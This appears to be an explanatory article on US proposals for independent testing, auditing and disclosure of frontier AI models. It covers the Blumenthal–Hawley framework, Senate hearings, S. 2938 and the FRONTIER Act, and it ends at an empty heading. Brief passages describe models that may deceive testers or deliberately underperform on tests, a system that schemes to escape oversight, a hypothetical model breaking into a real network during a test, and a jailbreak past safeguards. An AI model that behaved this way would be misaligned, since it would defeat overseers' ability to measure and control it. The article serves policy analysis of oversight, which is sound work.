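# Independent testing of AI systems and mandatory sharing of the results

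## What the Blumenthal–Hawley framework says

In independent testing, people who do not work for an AI company examine what its systems can do, how they behave, and whether the company's claims about their safety are true. No federal law in the United States requires such testing. AI companies test their own models, let in some outside testers on privately negotiated terms, and choose how much of the results to publish. A small federal centre also tests some models, but it has stopped publishing its reports. Reformers inside and outside Congress want to make outside testing a legal duty and to give the results, in comparable form, to regulators, business customers and the public. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an early plan for a federal law, a two-page framework, in September 2023. It would require companies to get a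 licence, test their models before release, and disclose more about them. The senators did not ask for outside testers, and they left open several other points that any working system has to settle.

### Models, evaluations and audits

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training on data. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4, the senators' example, is a general-purpose model, so people use the same model to write code, summarise contracts and discuss chemistry. Customers usually buy a system, which is the model together with the filters, tools and other software around it.

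An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers may give the model a few hundred tasks and score its answers, or spend days trying to get past its safeguards. They typically ask whether the model can write working malware, whether it deceives its users, and whether a determined person can get it to help with a weapon.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model before testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluation is the test itself, in which the model is given biology questions. An auditor checks whether the company ran that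 test, whether it ran it on the version it later released, and what managers did with the score. The two overlap in practice, since an auditor who doubts a score may run the evaluation again.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Their staff know the model best and can examine it at any stage of training, with the safeguards off. But they work for the firm that wants to sell the product, and that firm decides what to disclose.

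Outside testers are private firms, non-profit groups and academics. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most testers had only an ordinary user's access, and few got a model early or saw any of its inner workings. Developers and testers usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The reports that companies released with new models sometimes left out the methods or even the tester's name. Among the better examples, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues place that review on the lowest of the four levels of assurance in their scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems.

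Government testers can sometimes get more access. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release, in some cases with access to a model's intermediate reasoning and to internal documents, and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still doubt that governments can do most of the checking, because they struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with the industry. They would have private auditors carry out the checks while public authorities set the rules and punish bad audits.

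The recent history of the American centre supports some of that doubt and shows that government testing does not by itself make results public. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models that same month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

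Outside auditing of AI in the United States depends for now on companies' promises. After meeting with President Trump in late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a four-point accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stay with self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies keep their word.

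Critics want the duty written into law. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that earlier voluntary commitments covered only what the companies allowed, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. In a letter released in November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, complained that the Senate was moving too slowly and asked the next majority leader to support a "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

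### The five parts

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. At the time, Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The framework is an outline, not a bill, with no definitions, numerical thresholds or schedule of fines. Most of its sentences set out what Congress or companies "should" do. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as proposed.

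Its five parts are these:

- **Licensing.** An independent oversight body would run a licensing regime for certain AI developers.
- **Liability.** The oversight body and private citizens could take companies to court when their models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other recognised harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. It would also ban some harms outright, including sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent.
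- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose basic facts about their models, and the oversight body would keep a public database.
- **Consumers and children.** Companies that use AI for consequential decisions about people would have to tell them so and offer a human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

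The framework covers testing in its licensing and transparency parts. The liability part encourages testing indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for faults before release.

### The licensing part

Two groups of companies would have to register with the oversight body, according to the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal: those developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, and those developing models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. They would file information about their models. To hold a licence they would also have to maintain four programmes, which the senators name and do not describe:

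- risk management, which ordinarily means finding out how a model could do harm and limiting it;
- pre-deployment testing, before the model goes to users;
- data governance, or control over where training data comes from and how the company handles it;
- adverse incident reporting, so that the authorities hear about it when something goes wrong.

Readers differ on whether the licence would apply to a company or to each model. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes companies registering and then seeking a licence. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes licences for advanced models. A company licence could cover years of releases, while a licence for each model would require the regulator to decide on every release. The senators' phrase "companies seeking licenses" favours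 the company reading, but they do not say whether a developer needs the licence before it trains a model or only before it releases one.

The oversight body could audit companies applying for a licence, but it would have no duty to do so. This is the only place in the licensing part where someone outside the developer checks its work. On a strict reading, the power covers only applicants, so a company that already held a licence would fall outside it. That may just be loose drafting, but models and safeguards change often after release, so a bill would need to give the body a continuing power to audit.

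The new body would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggest "considering" whether state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, should have the same enforcement powers as the new body. Blumenthal and Hawley are both former state attorneys general. Blumenthal told the subcommittee that state officials, federal enforcement and private lawsuits all mattered, according to the transcript in the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

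The body's staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators want to prevent capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, and the revolving door, where officials leave for jobs at the companies they supervised. The rules cover these public employees but not private testers, who have no formal role in the framework. The body would also research and report on technical developments and on economic effects such as changes in employment.

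### The transparency part

Developers would have to disclose "essential information" about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies that build products on the model. The disclosures should be simple enough for both groups to understand. Test results would presumably come under accuracy and safety, though the senators don't mention them by name.

Independent researchers would also get access to the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. "Data" could mean the training data, the developer's test sets or records of how people use the model. It might not include the model itself, which researchers generally need to work with when looking for dangerous abilities. "Performance" is also vague and might not cover whether someone could misuse the model to attack a power grid.

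The remaining duties concern the public. Users would have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI model, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or mark them by other technical means. The oversight body would set up a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models and systems, including significant incidents and failures that caused harm. This database is the closest the senators come to a system for sharing results, but much of what testers learn could not safely go into it. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have good reason to keep many security details confidential and that outsiders need experts to interpret them. They therefore want auditors to see the private material and publish only their conclusions.

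### What the senators left open

The framework requires testing but does not say who should do it. A developer could meet the pre-deployment condition using only its own employees, as most already do. A bill could instead assign the tests to the oversight body, to private testers the body has approved, or to an auditor the company chooses. The last option is roughly what the six companies promised in 2026. The senators have since moved towards government testing. Their 2025 bill would make developers submit advanced systems for federal tests before release, as MacKenzie describes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. In a letter asking for a vote on the bill, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

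The framework also does not define an independent researcher. A university laboratory surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a firm paid by the developer does, or a rival developer, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's systems were among the more serious outside tests of their time. Someone would have to decide which researchers get access, check that they can keep sensitive material safe, and settle disputes when a developer refuses, but the senators do not assign these jobs to anyone.

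The framework calls for simple disclosures and sets no common format for reporting test results. Two developers could each state that their model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, one after an afternoon of multiple-choice questions and the other after weeks of work by specialists. A reader of the public database could not tell the two statements apart unless both developers had to report what they tested, how much effort they put into the testing, and which version of the model they used.

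Sympathetic readers noticed other gaps at the time. The Center for AI Policy wanted specific criteria for which models need a licence, with thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as training methods improve, and a fast track for clearly low-risk systems such as fraud detection. GPT-4 is a poor choice for a permanent threshold because more models reach its level every year. The group also listed what developers should have to analyse, including their models' ability to generate malware, design bioweapons, replicate on their own and deceive people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that lawmakers have to define safety, responsibility and harm before anyone can license a company for handling them well.

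The senators also do not say what should happen when a model tests badly. A developer must maintain a testing programme to hold a licence, but one whose model did badly in every test would still meet that condition. At the subcommittee's hearing on 12 September 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework a "strong and positive" step, but the law professor Woodrow Hartzog warned that audits, assessments and certifications are half-measures that can leave lawmakers with "the illusion that we've done enough". He objected that lawmakers who go straight to such procedures never ask whether a particular system should exist at all, though Crowell & Moring record that he did not dismiss the procedures themselves. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, told the same hearing that developers should not release models until they are safe, accurate and reliable. To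 make that a legal requirement, Congress would have to tie permission to release a model to its test results, and the framework contains no such rule.

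## Why outside testers are proposed

Blumenthal and Hawley would make developers test their models before release, but a developer could comply using only its own staff. People who want outsiders to do some of the testing give two reasons. First, a developer makes money when its model passes, so others should not have to take its word for the result. Second, a developer's staff tend to look for faults they already know about, so even an honest developer can miss others.

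### Developers mark their own work

A company earns little from a new model before release, and a bad test result can delay the release or require months of extra work on safeguards. The same company decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model, when to stop and what to publish. The results can come out too favourable even if nobody lies. A team that gets a worrying score may sincerely conclude that the test was faulty and try another, but it has little reason to recheck a reassuring score. Outsiders see only the tests the company chose to report. As Brundage and colleagues point out, they rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

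Former insiders described these pressures to the senators' subcommittee in September 2024. William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years, said that the company often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to coordinate releases of OpenAI's models. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Microsoft and Google, said that the incentives also affect individual employees. People who work on safety are promoted more slowly, she said, because they cannot prove that a harm they prevented would otherwise have happened.

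These witnesses had all left the companies they described, and Saunders had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. Toner praised the safety framework OpenAI had introduced since the India launch, though she had heard doubts about whether the company could keep to it. But the witnesses agreed that even under a good framework, the people who test a model answer to managers who want to release it.

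Hiring an outside firm does not by itself remove the conflict of interest. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes fully independent evaluation from evaluation under contract, where the developer is the customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. This fairly describes most private testing, but "entirely" is an overstatement because the British and American government institutes have also tested models. Many private testers are small, as Tech Policy Press notes, and can easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

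### Why more disclosure would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot give people good grounds for trust, because some information must stay secret and some needs experts to interpret it. If Congress made companies publish a full description of the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons, for example, the description would also help someone trying to get past them.

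The paper also gives four reasons to expect public information to become less useful. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for selected customers, so nobody else could examine them. They may publish less about their safeguards as criminals and foreign governments misuse AI more. Systems built from several interacting models will be harder to understand from their final answers. And a more capable model may give deceptive answers or deliberately do badly on a test, which would be hard to detect from the score alone.

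A company can describe its safety testing accurately and still leave outsiders unsure how thorough it is. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Hawley read out a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company tests extensively before every release and brings in external experts for reviews and independent audits. Asked whether that was accurate, Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but that the question was how much was enough and who decided. Altman's description would fit either of two situations that Toner said were possible in the industry in general: a safety team might join a project at the start, or it might get the product a couple of weeks before the launch deadline.

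Brundage and colleagues also make a commercial argument for auditors who can see confidential records. Careful developers spend money on safety, but careless ones can make the same safety claims while spending less, and customers cannot tell them apart. A credible audit would let careful developers prove their claims. But if only some companies take part, the conscientious ones bear the cost and the riskiest go unexamined, which is a reason to require audits by law.

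A weakness of this proposal is that the public still cannot see the evidence, so it has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would gain work from the proposed system. The paper partly addresses this concern by calling for a separate body to police the auditors.

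### What outsiders know, and what they don't

Outsiders would be useful even if every developer were candid. People who build something together come to share assumptions about it. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. Outsiders may also have skills that the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier model developers, says that developers can bring in outsiders to design tests in specialised fields or to add staff during busy periods of testing.

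The forum gives examples of problems a second look can find. A reviewer might notice that a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon really measures general knowledge of microbiology. Someone who re-runs a developer's test might find that the developer ran it incorrectly, or that slightly rewording a prompt changes the score. *FLARE-AI* adds that far more people could test a model from outside a company than from inside it, and that they can respond quickly when a new problem appears. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and pass on a good safeguard from one to another.

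Developers usually reply that outsiders know the model less well. The Frontier Model Forum stresses its members' deep knowledge of their own systems and holds that outside assessment can complement internal work but cannot replace it. That is true, and nobody at the Senate hearings proposed that developers stop testing. But outsiders know less partly because developers give them limited access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. They add that few evaluators have had access to the live systems inside a company, which makes it hard for them to judge whether its internal safeguards are good enough.

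This may be changing, because the heads of frontier AI companies recently committed to hosting outside assessors with access much like an employee's. Mitchell suggested something similar in 2024, when she told the senators that government staff bound by secrecy agreements could work inside a company and inspect its systems. If the companies keep their promise, outsiders could examine things that no test of a finished model reveals, such as how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses for its own work.

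The shortage of qualified testers is a harder problem. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do assessments that are both rigorous and secure. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 AI assurance companies in the British market, but they check AI of every kind, and few could judge whether a frontier model would help someone grow a pathogen. Governments compete for the same people. Mitchell told the subcommittee that big technology companies offer million-dollar pay packages, and Toner said she knew several people who wanted to work for the government but could not get through its hiring process.

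The forum notes that the field has no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, so even good testers may produce results that can't be compared. The forum's members are the companies that outsiders would test, so they have some interest in stressing the difficulties, and its report supports outside assessment only "where appropriate". The difficulties are still real, because if Congress required outside tests before there were enough qualified testers, developers would hire whoever was available.

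### What witnesses asked the senators to add

Altman raised outside testing with the subcommittee when he testified on 16 May 2023, before the framework existed. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he proposed an agency to license models, a set of safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, who could say whether a model met the stated thresholds. His written testimony called for "internal and external testing prior to release and publication of evaluation results". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later quoted that line in a letter to him about warnings from OpenAI's own staff.

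Four months after Altman's testimony, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body much like the one he had described, but they mentioned no auditor other than the body itself. Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that the country should "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Fortune (2025) called that testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

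The four witnesses of 17 September 2024 had the framework in front of them, and they wanted different things from it:

| Witness | Former employer or role | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, safety researcher | Outside testing before and after deployment, with results shared; protection for whistleblowers |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI, board member | Required audits for some systems; a federal authority to license auditors; disclosure of tests and internal use |
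| Margaret Mitchell | Google, researcher | Research funding; rigorous evaluation; documentation before and after release |
| David Evan Harris | Meta, civic integrity and responsible AI | Licensing, liability and labels for AI-generated content, all in binding form |

Saunders (2024), who went furthest on testing, wrote that an oversight organisation and transparency rules like those the senators proposed would be important steps towards shared outside tests, which implies that the framework did not yet provide for such tests. He did not say who should receive the results. Toner's proposal for licensed auditors, reported in *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, would fill another gap by defining who counts as a qualified tester.

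Mitchell welcomed independent checks because they could hold companies to their claims about how well their products work. She also worried that someone might pose as a researcher to misuse a model, and thought something similar had happened at Facebook. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account of the hearing from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), adds that the people who test models need proper vetting. Harris did not ask for outside testers. He thought the framework already contained most of the answers and cared more about Congress making them compulsory, after watching lobbyists in California get legislators to replace "shall" with "may".

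The witnesses did not settle how much of the testing the public should see. Saunders wanted results shared. Toner, asked about the first agreements between the federal testing institute and two developers, expected much of the work to happen in private and thought that reasonable. Both could be right if testers share their conclusions and withhold dangerous details, but neither witness specified which details to withhold.

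### What outsiders have found

Outsiders have found serious faults that developers had missed or had not looked for. The British and American government institutes found such faults before systems were released, and the developers made repairs. At the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal raised a more troubling case. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, reported that training data used by AI companies contained thousands of known images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell told him that she had worked on methods for finding problematic material in training data and that the industry had shown no interest. She added that searching for such images may also be illegal, which gave companies a legal excuse for not looking, in addition to a commercial one.

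Harris testified that for months companies made no serious effort to take down the models trained on this material. A few weeks before the hearing, he contacted several of them for an article. One of them, Runway, then removed its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a public website, though other copies stayed online. Harris could not say whether his questions had prompted the removal.

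A much larger study suggests that slow or invisible responses are common. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a real safety hazard, judged by developers' own published frameworks. The study then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company linked to the finding.

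The 86% figure may overstate how many warnings companies ignored, because the study would not count repairs that a developer made quietly or without crediting the tester. The figures also do not show how many of the faults developers already knew about. They do show that outsiders can produce many relevant findings, and that the public usually cannot tell whether anything was done about them. The study found little more action from policymakers, with some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in one case.

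### When a developer reports its own failure

A developer might also find and publish a serious failure itself. For example, a model could break into a real company's network during a cybersecurity test because someone set up the test incorrectly, and the developer could then investigate and publish an unflattering report.

Supporters of self-testing could fairly cite such a case, because the developer's staff would have records of the model's actions that an outside tester with an ordinary user's account would not see.

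But the public would have to rely on the developer to say how many such incidents there were and what went wrong. An auditor with access to the test records could check both. The same hypothetical case is also one reason against adding more testers, since each new organisation that ran such tests could also fail to isolate them properly.

### The danger of a weak check

A poor outside check can do more harm than no check if customers and officials treat a pass as proof of safety and stop asking questions. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supports careful outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Lawmakers seem to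 have defined the law's scope so narrowly that it did little to change employers' behavior.

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Even a completely independent tester can therefore give a dangerous model a good score if the test is bad.

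Others doubt that the testers are independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He argues that the forum's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that no rule of this kind can stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. His example is an invented brother and sister, one of whom evaluates the other's company, so he shows gaps in the rules but does not prove that any particular evaluation was biased.

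Developers keep changing their models, safeguards and software after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit may therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

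## Setting up the oversight body

Outside checks need a public authority to decide whose checks to accept, collect the results, and intervene when a developer refuses to cooperate. Blumenthal and Hawley called for such a body in 2023 but left most of its design open. Members of Congress have since drafted several versions, which differ on whether to create a new agency or use an existing department, whether its staff should test models or supervise private testers, and whether a developer should need permission to release a model or only have to report on it.

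### A new agency or an existing one

The main reason to create a new agency is independence. Congress could give the agency's leaders fixed terms, bar them from owning shares in the companies they oversee, and give the agency no duty to promote the industry. But a new agency would have to hire staff, find offices and computers, and write its rules before it could test any models. That could take years, and developers release new models every few months.

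An existing department already has offices, lawyers and people with security clearances. The Department of Energy also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so some of its scientists have the expertise and clearance to check a model's answers about them. The Department of Commerce sets technical standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and houses the small federal centre that tests models now. Senators proposed a safety review office in Commerce two years ago, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024) describes. The main bills since then also rely on existing departments.

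The drawback is that a department answers to the president. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, states that officials at the federal centre, an independent division of Commerce, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that arrangement lasts, outsiders will have reason to question any test result that suits the president.

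A department can also control AI with old powers that nobody designed for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes the case. The department relied on a rarely used authority and cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. The concern later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. The two sides then negotiated privately for 18 days. The government can evidently stop a model without an oversight body, but a law could require it to publish its criteria and give its reasons.

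### Testing models or supervising testers

Government testers can work with classified material and have no customers to please, but they need specialists, computing power and secure rooms, which are expensive. The most detailed budget is in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated in June. The draft would have established the federal centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for three years, ten times the centre's present budget. It would also have let the centre charge fees to large developers and private verifiers and spend the money without waiting for Congress.

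The draft would also have let the centre hire technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. That is generous for a federal scientist, but far below the million-dollar packages Mitchell described to the Senate subcommittee. Congress would still have had to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* pointed out that President Trump had tried to establish the centre by executive order, but it would have no funding without congressional approval.

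An oversight body that supervises private testers costs taxpayers less than one that runs the tests itself, because developers pay for the tests. It can also be smaller, though it needs lawyers, inspectors and people who can tell a good test from a bad one. It may learn less about the models, since its staff would mostly read other people's reports.

Companies may also be wary of confiding in an office that both tests and enforces. The June draft barred any government from using information that a company gave the centre to regulate the activity the information concerned, which might make developers more candid. But the draft also required the centre to refer matters arising from audits to the Attorney General, and it did not clearly explain how the centre could do so while respecting that restriction. Congress could avoid the conflict by separating voluntary research from compulsory testing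 and letting enforcers use only information that companies are compelled to provide.

### Permission to release, or a duty to report

Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission before it acts. This is the strongest control available, because a dissatisfied regulator can withhold the licence. It is also the hardest to run. If each model needed a licence, officials would have to reach a defensible decision on every major release, quickly enough that the delay did not itself penalise the developer. They would probably also have to defend some refusals in court.

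A reporting system needs far fewer people. Developers file documents, and officials check that the documents are complete and truthful. Developers still decide whether to release their models, so reporting that a model is dangerous would not by itself keep it off the market.

Compulsory access falls between the two. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, took this approach in his Secure AI Act. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding, compares the Act with the government's voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, which lets companies offer frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. The Act would make access compulsory, but developers would not need approval to release a model or have to fix what the testers found. The director of the National Security Agency would share guidance, and the companies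 would decide whether to follow it.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to go further by giving the government the power to block unsafe models and creating a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The power to block could work without licences if officials intervened only when they had a reason to. Officials would then have to act in time, whereas under a licensing system the developer has to wait.

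### The senators' own bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would use an existing department and government testers. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to start an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

The programme would cover any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This would stop the department from changing on its own which systems it covers. Contrary to what the Center for AI Policy had recommended, it would also make the threshold hard to change as developers learn to build more capable systems with less computing. Warner's Secure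 AI Act defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than a fixed threshold, so someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over materials the secretary asked for, including the system's code, training data, weights, and detailed information about its training and design. Most outside testers today get far less. The duty could begin early, because the senators count a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run.

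The department would offer standardised, classified testing to estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". This broad category includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives its operators or tries to escape their oversight. It also includes a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. Testers can try to make a model deceive them, but no laboratory test will show how a model will affect the labour market.

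The department's red teams, testers who act as attackers, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. Private testers have a small role. The programme would arrange classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations, presumably ones in which the evaluators do not know whose model they are testing, but only "to the extent feasible". That wording would probably let an official skip them if they were inconvenient.

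### No pass mark and no public database

S. 2938 would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without taking part in the programme and supplying what the secretary asks for. It sets no other condition, such as a minimum score or government approval, although short accounts describe it as mandatory testing before release, which could suggest that a model has to pass. A developer could supply everything the secretary asks for, receive a report that its model gives expert help with nerve agents, and release the model the next day without breaking this law.

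The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not explicitly require a developer to wait for the results before releasing a model. The department could argue that a company that releases its model halfway through a test is not really participating, but a court might disagree. Congress could settle this with one sentence. The ban on deployment covers only release outside the company, so a developer that refused to take part could keep using its model internally, though it would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing.

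Under the bill, each developer would get a formal report on the tests of its own system, and Congress would get a summary and analysis of the tests as part of a wider plan. The bill would not create the public database that the senators proposed in 2023, and much of the testing would be classified. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes a sponsor's statement that the programme would work while "providing the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises". The department might choose to publish something, but the bill would not require it to.

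The senators describe the programme as a way of gathering evidence for a later law, which makes these gaps easier to understand. The secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and suggest whether Congress should create a new office or agency or provide more funding. It would also propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing. Separately, the department would develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

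The independent licensing body proposed in 2023 has become a possible recommendation in a future report. Gathering evidence first is reasonable, because officials will write better licensing rules after testing some models. But the department would have only 270 days between its deadline for starting the programme and its deadline for the plan, and the senators authorise no money for either. Unless Congress added funding, the department would have to take staff and computing time from its other work.

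### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), based on their June draft, as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license private verifiers to judge whether the largest developers control their risks adequately. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary. The sponsors do not mention Senate confirmation, a fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the post would have little independence from the administration.

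The bill is about catastrophic risk, which the sponsors define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bill is much narrower than the senators' 2023 framework, which also covered facial recognition and civil rights.

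Developers fall into three tiers. The financial thresholds cover the preceding 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
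| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Each tier adds to the duties of the tier below, so a company in the top tier must meet every duty in the table. Because a company must meet both financial tests to move up, the tiers reflect business size more than danger. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion of investors' money on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would publish a report on its model but would not need an auditor or a verifier, however capable the model was.

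The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors ask that each threshold be set where it best captures the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, accounting for more efficient algorithms. If algorithms become more efficient, this will often mean lowering the computing threshold, which the under secretary would have to ask Congress to do.

The FRONTIER Act would create a register of large developers rather than a system for licensing them. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement and had paid the fee. But the statement contains only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and the under secretary would have no power to reject a developer because its models are unsafe. The fee would cover the cost of running the register. The June draft's $100 million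 a year has been dropped, and nothing replaces it to pay for licensing verifiers or reading their reports.

### The Senate alternatives

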